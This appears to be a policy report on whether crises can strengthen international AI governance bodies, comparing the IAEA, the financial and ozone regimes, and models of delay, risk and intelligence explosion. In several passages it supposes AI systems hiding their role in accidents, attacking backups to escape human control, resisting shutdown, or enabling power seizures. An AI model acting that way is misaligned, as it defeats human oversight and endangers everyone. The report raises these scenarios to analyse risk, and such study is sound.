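# AI catastrophes and the limits of strengthening international institutions after each crisis

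## How do international bodies gain powers after a crisis?

No international body can currently order a company or a state to open its artificial intelligence (AI) systems to inspection or to stop building them. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, several governments run institutes that test new models, and the largest developers have made voluntary promises about safety. Many people who think these measures are inadequate also doubt that governments will agree to much more in ordinary times. They propose starting with a modest international body and expanding its powers step by step, as accidents and near-accidents persuade governments that they need it.

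The usual precedent for strengthening an international body after a crisis is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It began in 1957 with few powers and gained some important ones after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl and after inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Critics of the analogy say it assumes that somebody will be able to respond after a disaster, and that an AI disaster might leave nobody able to do so. Assessing this objection requires knowing what powers the IAEA and similar bodies gained from crises, how they gained them, and how quickly.

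### Terms

Crisis-driven growth occurs when an international body gains powers, money or members because a crisis exposed what it could not do. Incremental strengthening is a strategy that relies on this pattern. Governments create a body with modest powers and expand them step by step, mostly after incidents. The alternative is to grant powers in advance, so that the body has legal authority, a working staff and equipment before the first serious incident.

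A disaster is recoverable if the survivors can still govern themselves, find the cause and prevent a repetition, however many people died. The Second World War was recoverable by this definition, and a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions could be too. An unrecoverable disaster ends humanity or permanently removes its ability to correct what went wrong. A permanent seizure of power by AI systems, or by a small group using them, might be unrecoverable even if it killed comparatively few people.

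A decisive failure is a single event, or a short chain of events, that is unrecoverable. Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller harms from AI add up to an unrecoverable state without any one decisive event. A warning shot is an incident serious enough to change political minds but mild enough for institutions to survive and act on it. Many recoverable disasters are not warning shots, because they change nobody's mind.

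### From shock to new power

The best-known account of why governments change course after a shock comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon pictured policymaking as three parallel streams. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe them as the problems that compete for policymakers' attention, the solutions that people inside and outside government have worked out, and current political conditions. A policy window is an opportunity, often a brief one, to join the three streams, and policy entrepreneurs are the people who put time, energy and resources into joining them.

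Governments often overlook a problem until something draws their attention to it. Kingdon called a crisis or disaster that does this a focusing event. Thomas Birkland tightened this loose definition in 1997, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) treats his version as the standard one in disaster research. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that causes harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a definable place or community, and that the public and policymakers learn of at virtually the same time. He kept the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

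A crisis generally helps an international body gain powers in two ways. It reveals that nobody had the duty, or the right, to do something that in hindsight somebody plainly should have done. It also makes vetoes harder to sustain for a time. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and many international bodies decide by consensus, so one important government can hold up a reform for decades with little political harm to itself. After a disaster, that government has to defend its refusal to a frightened public.

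Officials then have to produce a text, and they rarely have time to write one from nothing. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch, so people may need to prepare solutions before policymakers take an interest. They add that most opportunities to change policy pass unused.

A new task also needs a body to carry it out, usually one that already exists. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues studied past crises in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) and found that governments speed up their use of existing mandates and forums but seldom create new ones on the spot. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack infected more than 200,000 computers within a day but changed little internationally, which they attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

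The best evidence for the theory is domestic. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and handles oil spills. DeLeo and colleagues cite the case, but they also report research finding that policy windows tend to open as experience with a problem accumulates, not after single events. A new law is also weak evidence of learning, since legislators often just send more money to existing programmes. Kingdon developed his ideas to explain national politics, and scholars have only recently tried to extend them to international organisations, mainly the European Union. Governments must also ratify a treaty after negotiating it, a hurdle that an act of Congress does not face.

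### The atomic agency, 1957 to 1997

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. His chief aim was to reverse the arms race by reducing Soviet and American stocks of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs) until neither side had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. David Fischer, a former senior official of the agency, recalled in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind, and that by 1957, when the agency was under way, none of them was likely to be achieved soon.

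The states that founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 1957 (IAEA, 1997) gave it narrow rights of inspection. Its inspectors could go where a government had received nuclear help through the agency, or where the governments concerned invited them. The largest single extension of their work came in 1970 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. That treaty came from years of bargaining rather than directly from an accident or an exposed programme, so even the agency, the standard example of crisis-driven growth, only partly fits the pattern. In practice, inspectors checked only the material a state had declared, at the places where it had declared it, and this weakness mattered later.

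The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 fits the sequence much better. Radioactive material drifted across Europe, and the outside world learned of the accident two days later, when workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected abnormal radiation. No general treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. After the American reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had already drawn up voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency help, which the agency published in 1984 and 1985. In the summer of 1986, government experts in Vienna took about four weeks to turn these guidelines into two draft treaties, one on early notification and one on assistance.

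The agency's General Conference adopted the notification treaty and the treaty on assistance at a special session on 24–26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. The notification treaty came into force a month later, on 27 October, though treaties commonly stall at ratification. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties to it.

Under the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a state must report the time, place and nature of an accident to the agency, and must notify the states the accident may affect, either directly or through the agency. The duty applies where radioactive material has crossed a border, or may cross one, in amounts that matter for another country's safety. It does not cover a near miss that stays inside one country. The agency gained the job of passing on accident reports and arranging help, but not the right to inspect reactors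 for safety without an invitation or to close them. States adopted a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants only in 1994, and that treaty relies on national reports which other governments review.

Iraq exposed a different gap in the inspection system. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and agency inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they found a large hidden programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors had been visiting all along. Routine inspections had missed the programme, and its discovery depended on a war that other states had fought over Kuwait.

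The remedy took six years. In 1993 the agency's staff began work on a package of reforms that they hoped to finish in two years. They could carry out some of the reforms under existing agreements, but the rest needed new legal authority. The agency's Board of Governors approved the text for that, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, including some research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors may ask to visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' in some cases, and may take swabs to detect traces of undeclared enrichment. Each state signs its own copy of the protocol and may decline to do so. Iran signed in 2003 but has never ratified it.

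Accident reporting took five months to agree and foreign inspection took six years, probably because inspection required governments to give up more. A government that agrees to report accidents has nothing to report until one happens, whereas inspections of its factories and laboratories are a burden every year and could leak commercial secrets. If this explanation is right, the speed of agreement after Chernobyl is a poor guide to how quickly states would accept intrusive inspection in any field.

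Four decades of growth did not give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) any power to punish. Wasil (2024) stresses in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the agency inspects, evaluates evidence and reports, while enforcement depends on the UN Security Council and individual governments. When its inspectors found Iran in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency could refer the matter to the Council. Sanctions followed, then a deal with Iran that took effect in 2016 and that the United States left in 2018.

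### Banks and the ozone layer

The 2008 financial crisis set off the same sequence in a field with no central treaty organisation. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators, mainly from rich countries, had been meeting since 1999 in the Financial Stability Forum, which was created in response to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. In April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board. They admitted all G20 members to the Board and gave it a broader mandate to watch for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinate rules against them.

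Wilkinson and colleagues treat the 2008 financial crisis as the model of a crisis that empowered existing institutions. The reforms that followed included the Basel III standards on how much capital banks must hold, and a scoring system for the largest banks. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and a capital surcharge. The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no binding obligations, so national regulators have to turn what it agrees into law. Wilkinson and colleagues add that poorer countries, which the crisis also hit, had little say in the new rules but had to accept them.

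The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, was designed to be strengthened in steps. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported the "ozone hole" over Antarctica. The protocol followed in September 1987. It was deliberately moderate at first, with a freeze on CFCs and then a cut of half by the end of the century.

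The Montreal Protocol has what people call a start-and-strengthen design because it includes a procedure for tightening its own limits. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The parties may then tighten the limits on any substance the protocol already covers, and if they cannot agree unanimously, a qualified majority can bind the rest without a new round of ratification. The parties used this procedure quickly, agreeing in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000 and in 1992 to move the date for developed countries to 1996.

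The Montreal Protocol differs from the responses to Chernobyl and the banking crisis. The ozone hole helped to produce the treaty, but tightening it later required only a scheduled review and better measurements, not another disaster. States had also given up part of their veto at the outset, before they knew exactly how they would be outvoted. The protocol therefore contained one quite strong power from the start, although it is often cited in favour of starting small. The parties still have to agree and ratify an amendment to bring in new substances. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers the gases that replaced CFCs. Wilkinson and colleagues note that a full draft led by the United States had been ready for years before governments were willing to adopt it.

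### The same strategy for AI

Wasil describes how several scholars and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came to see the IAEA as a possible model. Most proposals involve a body that would set safety standards for advanced AI and monitor whether developers follow them. Some would also have it track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. The body might also run an emergency centre so that governments could share information in the first hours of an incident.

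Not all of these proposals depend on a crisis, but the argument for starting small and waiting does. Its supporters would say that governments will not give an international body strong powers over AI now, so demanding them would achieve nothing. A weak body is achievable, and it can hire experts, agree on definitions, and get rival governments used to meeting. When an accident comes, governments will then have somewhere to take the problem, as they had the IAEA in Vienna after Chernobyl in 1986. The IAEA's founding gives the argument some support, since it followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which had made the danger of atomic weapons plain. By contrast, Wasil observed in 2024 that experts were still debating whether, when and how the most serious threats from AI would appear.

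Wilkinson and colleagues give the fullest recent statement of the crisis half of the argument in a paper published in March 2026 by Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs. They hold that current AI politics, especially the rivalry between the United States and China, makes binding and enforceable coordination on many aspects of the technology close to impossible, and that better summits will not change this. Rapid progress may become feasible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore, and they think a crisis could bring that about. The crisis might be a failure of the financial system, a misuse of autonomous weapons, or a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Crises, they write, "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a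 solution".

The paper treats a crisis as unwelcome and as insufficient on its own to produce good results. It argues that past crises frequently produced "governance of some kind", but that its quality depended on what people had prepared, and it cites the response to COVID-19 as a cautionary example. Most of the paper is therefore advice on preparation, and its main proposal is an "off-the-shelf" treaty. Governments would settle the treaty's scope, main obligations and technical language in calm conditions, and leave the most contentious questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until the treaty is up for approval. The text should be modular, so that negotiators can choose the parts that fit the crisis, and should rely where possible on existing enforcement mechanisms. Agreed "red lines" would define unacceptable risks, and a breach would trigger specific protocols, such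 as the reporting of threats from AI-assisted design of biological weapons.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want the national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to have formal duties in a crisis. They recommend that governments write emergency powers with defined triggers and judicial limits, open back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, and rehearse for a crisis. They want developers to build in "circuit breakers" that interrupt dangerous outputs and "kill switches" that shut down or pause a system. Nearly all of these measures are meant to have a text and a capable body ready when a crisis creates the political opportunity to act. They call this approach, which depends on a crisis occurring, "explicitly second-best" to an agreement that governments and companies reach ahead of time.

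The paper does not consider a crisis that leaves no governments to respond. It mentions existential risk as something rival powers fear if they lose the race for advanced AI, and as the motive of some advocates of regulation. Wilkinson and colleagues do not take sides between these advocates and those with other motives. Their scenarios are severe, including engineered pathogens that overwhelm health systems worldwide and coups carried out with the help of AI, but in each of them governments are still there to negotiate afterwards. The worst outcome they examine is a crisis after which states respond badly or fail to agree. They present even kill switches, which would have to work during a crisis, mainly as a way to prevent further escalation and build trust for later governance.

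## Why might that pattern fail for AI?

Governments survived Chernobyl, and no worse reactor accident happened while their experts drafted new agreements in Vienna. The banking crisis and the ozone hole also left governments in place with time to respond. An AI disaster might leave no government in place, or it might follow the first clear warning so quickly that international institutions would get new powers too late.

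### Five premises

Anyone who founds a weak AI body and counts on crises to strengthen it has to believe five things:

1. A serious incident will happen before any unrecoverable disaster.
2. People will recognise the incident for what it is, including the part that AI played in it.
3. The body and its member governments will come through the incident able to act.
4. The incident will move those governments to grant new powers.
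5. Enough time will remain to agree on the powers and start using them.

The strategy fails if any one of the five premises is false. All five held for Chernobyl. The WannaCry attack was obvious and left every government intact, but it did little to motivate them to create new institutions. In Iraq, the problem was hard to recognise because routine inspections had missed the secret programme.

The pattern could fail for AI at different steps. A small group that used AI to seize power might control the governments that would need to strengthen the international body. Accumulative risk might never produce a distinct incident for anyone to recognise. If an AI system could hide its part in an accident, people would not recognise the accident as AI-related, even if it was widely reported.

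Moderate doubts about each premise add up, so a critic can challenge the argument without proving any premise false. If each of the five premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 59%. At 80% each, it would be 33%. But the premises are not independent, and two of them are in tension. A worse incident is more likely to prompt governments to act but less likely to leave them able to, and nobody can choose how bad an accident will be.

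The objection doesn't count against founding a modest body, which could do useful work even if no crisis ever led to its expansion. It also has less force against a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten its limits through scheduled reviews without a new disaster. Those reviews also take time, though, so the last premise still matters there.

### No second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal risk that its owner can endure, while a genocide that destroys a people is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. They would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", which is close to the meaning of "unrecoverable disaster"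 in this report.

Bostrom thought that humanity learned to deal with danger by trial and error. His examples include Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical disaster, the world wars and AIDS. People have been through many such disasters and adjusted after each. An existential catastrophe would leave them no chance to adjust, so he called the reactive approach "unworkable" for existential risks. His list of ways humanity might end already included a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. He wanted foresight instead of reaction, and a willingness to accept the economic costs and moral drawbacks of acting early. He also held that respect for national sovereignty was no legitimate excuse for failing to counter a major existential risk. No state has accepted that principle by joining the International Atomic Energy Agency.

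Nobody can learn from an unrecoverable disaster after it happens, but people may still learn from smaller accidents with the same causes. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they did not need a nuclear war to see why it would be useful. So a defender of incremental strengthening can accept everything Bostrom wrote about terminal risks and still expect institutions to improve in response to lesser incidents.

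In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, put forward the idea of a first critical try. At some point developers will run, for the first time, a system capable enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. They may have tested many weaker systems, but never one with that capability. If the attempt fails, nobody will be left to try again. Yudkowsky thought people could solve the technical problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, which is roughly how science usually proceeds. To show how slow that process can be, he pointed out that most neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, relied for decades on one mathematical function before researchers found and popularised a simpler one that worked better.

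Yudkowsky was writing about engineers, and his argument changes somewhat when applied to institutions. Governments learn more slowly than engineers, which makes the problem worse. But an international body would need only the authority and competence to stop an attempt that looked dangerous, not the knowledge to build a safe superintelligence. It would need that authority and competence before the attempt. Much of the disagreement depends on a separate question, whether accidents with weaker systems would reliably come first and provide lessons that apply to stronger ones.

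By 2026 the argument had reached mainstream policy proposals. On 6 July the think tank Strategic Foresight Group released *The Essential Convergence* in Geneva, a report proposing a global compact on extreme AI risks. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), a press account of the report, says that air accidents usually lead to safer flying and financial crises to closer oversight, but that some AI failures might be too serious to allow a second chance. *The Essential Convergence* itself asks "whether any risk that threatens the survival of civilization should be tolerated at all". Under this approach, developers and governments would have to show that they have the dangerous possibilities under control, and critics would no longer have to show that a disaster will happen.

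The report proposes a two-key system, in which developers and independent overseers would both have to approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models. This system would be useless if governments introduced it only after the release that caused a catastrophe. According to Founding Fuel, the report also proposes an international exchange for reports of incidents and near misses, which would allow countries to keep learning from experience with some safeguards already in place.

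In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an opinion article for *Time*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". By writing "another", Miotti concedes that there have already been warnings. If so, the pattern relies on the doubtful premises that warnings move governments to act and that enough time remains afterwards.

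### The case for trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, made the best-known opposing case in *Searching for Safety* (1988), more than a decade before Bostrom's paper. Writing about chemicals, nuclear power and medicine, he argued that societies usually become safer by taking risks and recovering from their mistakes. He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought that people chose prevention far too readily.

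*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a long review, describes Wildavsky's contrast between two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Under anticipation, a central authority slowly and carefully controls what people may try, to prevent errors. Under resilience, many people try things independently, and everyone learns from the failures. Wildavsky mocked anticipation as "trial without error". Its downside is easy to miss because nobody sees the cure or the safer machine that a ban kept off the market.

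His reasons were general. Nobody can be certain what a new technology will do, and the same technology often brings both harm and safety, so banning it gives up the safety too. He also argued that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail, which he called the rule of sacrifice. A market, for example, survives because individual firms go bankrupt. If a government protects every firm from failure, the economy loses its ability to adapt.

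Another main claim of *Searching for Safety*, according to Martin Katzman's review, is that wealthier societies are safer. Rich countries have higher life expectancy and fewer injuries at work than poor ones, and they became rich partly by accepting risks. Katzman agreed that wealthier societies are safer on average but doubted that additional wealth always makes a society safer, since relatively poor Utah had a much higher life expectancy than wealthier Nevada.

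Applied to AI, this is a serious argument for letting people use new systems widely, watching what goes wrong, and regulating what turns out to need it. Wildavsky would probably have disliked a powerful international regulator at any stage, since he preferred markets to bureaucracies. But like those who expect crises to strengthen an international AI body, he assumed that people would be able to learn from an error after making it.

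That assumption holds only under Wildavsky's own conditions. His rule of sacrifice needs parts that can fail without bringing down the whole. His case for backups, as Short notes, works only if a part and its backup fail independently, and complex systems with tightly linked parts often break that condition. AI could break it badly, because copies of one model running in many banks, hospitals and power companies would share the same faults, and an AI system trying to escape human control could attack the backups on purpose.

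Wildavsky had described the exception ten years earlier. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society with so little confidence in its institutions or surroundings that "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe". Reacting to difficulties they could overcome would no longer be enough for people there, who would have to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". Wildavsky and Weiner were describing how a society might come to see its situation, and they did not claim that any technology had created such a situation. But they distinguished between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters, as Bostrom later did.

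A second condition, however, supports resilience. Short reports that Wildavsky favoured anticipation only when people can predict what will change and know what to do about it, and they can do neither very well with advanced AI. Two of Wildavsky's conditions therefore conflict for AI, because early rules are likely to be wrong when people know so little, but having no rules is dangerous when a disaster could be unrecoverable.

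The second consideration seems weightier for the narrow class of AI systems that could cause such a disaster. Governments can usually repeal a bad rule, though they may be slow and people may suffer in the meantime. For other AI systems, from medical software to self-driving cars, Wildavsky's argument still looks good. But it is hard to decide which systems belong in the dangerous class, and a regulator that cannot tell will be tempted to include too many.

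Wildavsky took the improving safety of modern societies as evidence that new technologies bring more safety than danger. Short replied that many supposedly new hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, often because governments had paid for public health monitoring. Trial and error works much better when somebody is looking for the errors, which is an argument for giving even a weak AI body the right to receive incident reports from the start.

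### How delay and danger combine

A small model shows how the premises about survival and time work together. Its inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of the real danger. Suppose that serious AI incidents happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and that each has a probability q of being unrecoverable. Governments start work on new powers right after the first incident, and the powers take effect L years later.

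For the strategy to succeed, the first incident has to be recoverable, which has probability 1 − q. Then L years have to pass without an unrecoverable incident. Since unrecoverable incidents happen at an average rate of qλ a year, the probability of getting through L years without one is exp(−qλL), where exp is the exponential function. Multiplying the two gives the chance of reaching the new powers:

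(1 − q) · exp(−qλL)

The table gives this chance assuming an average of one serious incident a year (λ = 1). In one row, q doubles every year after the first incident, as it might if AI systems were becoming more capable faster than people learned to control them. For that row, the formula uses the total of the rising risk over the L years instead of qL.

| Probability that an incident is unrecoverable (q) | L = 2 years | L = 4 years | L = 6 years |
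|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, constant | 86% | 78% | 70% |
| 0.05 at first, doubling every year up to 1 | 77% | 32% | 5% |
| 0.1, constant | 74% | 60% | 49% |
| 0.5, constant | 18% | 7% | 2% |

Governments took about six years to get from the discoveries in Iraq to the Model Additional Protocol. If they moved as fast as they did after Chernobyl and needed only five months, the chance of a treaty taking effect in time with q = 0.1 would be 86% instead of 49%. Speed therefore matters a good deal, but with q = 0.5, even a treaty that took effect on the day of the first incident would come too late half the time, because half of all first incidents would be unrecoverable. Only measures already in force could improve on that, by making incidents rarer or less dangerous.

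The row in which q doubles is perhaps the most instructive. With a two-year delay, it is only nine percentage points below the constant case (77% against 86%), but with a four-year delay it is 46 points below (32% against 78%). A government that judged the danger by the first incident would badly overestimate how much time it had. The model does not show how fast AI is likely to advance, which has to be estimated from other evidence.

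The risk could also fall after a serious accident, because companies might fix the cause without waiting for a treaty and safety research might improve. If q started at 0.1 and halved every year, the chance of reaching the new powers after six years would be 78%, compared with 49% if q stayed the same. Someone who expects people to learn quickly from each accident can therefore use the same model to defend incremental strengthening.

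In the model so far, the first incident always leads governments to act. If it does so only some of the time, more incidents have to happen before anyone starts work, and any of them could be unrecoverable. Let m be the share of recoverable incidents that lead governments to act. The chance that such an incident comes before an unrecoverable one is (1 − q)m divided by (1 − q)m + q, which replaces 1 − q in the formula. If only one recoverable incident in five leads governments to act, the strategy's chance of success for q = 0.1 and L = 2 drops from 74% to 53%, almost as large a drop as if governments always acted but took six years to respond.

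The simplest reply is that q is zero, which would mean that every disaster is recoverable and the objection fails. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies comes close to saying this. It claims that people are not powerful enough to create a weapon that could annihilate humanity, but are strong enough to recover from their errors in science and technology. This is a sweeping claim about technologies that do not yet exist, and past recoveries cannot establish it without some reason to think that AI will behave like earlier inventions. However, the strategy still works fairly well if q is small. If q stays at 0.01, with one incident a year and a delay of six years, the chance of reaching the new powers is 93%.

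The model omits a lot, including accumulative risk. It also treats getting the powers as success, although weak or badly designed powers might not prevent anything. Its main use is to identify the numbers the two sides would have to argue about. The case for waiting for crises depends on q being low and staying low until governments act.

### What can survivors learn from history?

Humanity has come through every war, epidemic and industrial accident so far, and international bodies have often gained powers afterwards. But this record is an unreliable basis for estimating q, because it contains only crises that someone survived to describe.

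Studies of how institutions grow tend to pick cases where an institution did grow. Researchers can correct part of this bias fairly easily by including cases such as the WannaCry attack, after which institutions grew little, but they cannot include any case in which humanity failed to survive.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this gap makes the past look safer than it was. They wrote mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions. If a large enough asteroid had hit Earth in the last million years, no one would exist to look for the crater. The lack of such a crater therefore seems to be weak evidence of how often these impacts happen. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could observe.

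Ćirković and colleagues use a supervolcano as their main example. Suppose that in each million-year period there is a 50% chance of an enormous eruption, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. The probability of an eruption that humans survive is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability of no eruption is 0.5. Among histories with survivors, the share that contain an eruption is 0.05 divided by 0.55, or one in eleven. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. This discrepancy grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier, and they concluded that the chance of an event that would certainly kill everyone can't be reliably estimated from history.

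If this is right, most of the comfort that people take from past survival is unfounded. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning is wrong. He accepts the arithmetic but thinks it applies to a different question, which is what survivors would expect to see if they already knew that the chance of an eruption was 50%. Real survivors do not know the chance and are trying to estimate it from what they see.

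Humans' survival is itself evidence about the chance of an eruption. If that chance were 50% in each period, humans would survive ten periods in a row only about once in 400 attempts. If it were one in eleven, they would survive ten periods 43% of the time. People who find that they have lasted that long should therefore lean strongly towards the lower figure. Thomas holds that this effect exactly cancels the bias that Ćirković and colleagues found. The rate of eruptions that survivors observe is then a fair guide to the true rate, as long as the record is long enough. Overlooking the evidence from survival is a form of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how likely something was before the latest piece of evidence.

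Thomas supports this with a story about two observers. Jack lives on Earth and would not exist if a fatal eruption had happened there. Jill studies Earth's history from the safety of Mars. Only Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died. But they have the same geological record and know the same facts about eruptions, so it is hard to see why they should reach different conclusions. If Jill can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, then so can Jack. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar point with an imaginary planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Seeing a blue sky adds nothing to what the inhabitants have already learned about the risk from the historical record.

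Thomas's reply seems persuasive, although he expects other philosophers to dispute one step, about how to reason when the number of people who ever exist depends on the outcome. If he is right, the selection problem gives no separate reason to think that AI is more dangerous than it looks, and humanity's long survival does count as evidence that the kinds of danger it has long faced rarely wipe out humanity.

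That evidence does not carry over easily to AI. Thomas's result depends on a long record of the same kind of event, and he says at the outset that there is little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe. Bostrom made the same point in a later essay, *Existential Risk*, describing new technologies as bringing "threats we have no track record of surviving". We can learn a good deal about the risk from asteroids from two hundred thousand years without a fatal one, but that record is no evidence about the risk from superintelligence.

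A formula from Ćirković and colleagues can be used to interpret AI's growing record of incidents. They found that when the lethality of a type of disaster is unknown, each one people survive makes high lethality less likely. People who have seen no disasters have learned nothing about how lethal one would be. Suppose someone starts by treating all values of q, the probability that a disaster is lethal, as equally likely. After they see ten serious but recoverable AI incidents, the formula gives an average estimate for q of one in twelve, or about 8%. After only one such incident, the estimate would be one in three.

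But the formula assumes that q is the same for every incident. If each generation of AI is more capable than the last, ten accidents with early systems may provide very little evidence about the eleventh, which might involve a system that can resist attempts to shut it down. People would then grow more confident with each incident they survived, even as the next one became more dangerous.

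## How fast could AI advance compared with the time institutions need?

If governments start work on new powers after a warning, AI systems may improve a great deal before those powers are in place. Powers that would have prevented the first accident may then be useless against the next. How fast AI improves depends above all on whether AI systems take over AI research, and on whether that research then speeds up or stalls.

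### Good's machine

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design one better than itself. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out a step that Good left implicit, that each new machine can repeat the process.

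An intelligence explosion now usually means accelerating progress that results from AI systems doing AI research. I. J. Good was too confident that one would follow once machines could do this work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that AI could do all of the research without speeding it up. The difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them, or a shortage of something else, such as chips, might limit the research.

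Takeoff is the passage from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. It is fast if it takes weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff more narrowly, as one lasting "minutes, hours, or days", and Yudkowsky's premise was that self-improvement past a critical point would reach superintelligence in weeks or less (both quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*). Recent calculations tend to give one to three years, which is much longer but still short for negotiating a treaty.

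### The returns to research

Most of these calculations concern software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that determine how much a developer can get out of its chips. The reason, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), is that a company can use a better AI system in its own research and development (R&D) almost at once, while better chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years.

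The central quantity is r, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of capability needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, because ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, each doubling of capability also doubles the effective number of researchers, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

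If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work and takes 71% as long. If r is 1, the extra work cancels out the extra researchers and the pace stays the same. If r is below 1, progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
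|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | 98 months | No limit |
| 1 | 100% | 40 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 89% | 25 months | 37 months |
| 2 | 71% | 13 months | 14 months |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about eight years if r is 0.8 and about two years if r is 1.2, so a modest error in estimating r makes a big difference to the time governments have. The last column, which includes the first four months, shows when software would become infinitely capable according to the formula. The formula must stop working before those 14 or 37 months have passed, because chips or something else will run short.

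The acceleration described here depends on AI joining the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies estimating that software progress does not accelerate by itself when the number of researchers stays fixed. One of these is a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published by the research group Forethought.

### How short can the loop get?

AI progress comes in rounds, although the formula models it as smooth. In each round, developers design a system, train it, and use it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that other researchers have neglected it.

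If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Capability may then grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot approach infinity by a fixed date. That would require the length of the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that ran on the computers they were improving. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and the whole infinite series would take four years.

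Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get anywhere near zero. This limit could matter by the tenth doubling, which takes about five days in the table if r is 2, whereas Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently take three months or more. Doublings could still arrive every few days if each new generation brought many of them at once, or if developers kept improving one model without retraining it from scratch. Neither is impossible, but the later doublings in such a series deserve much less trust than the first few.

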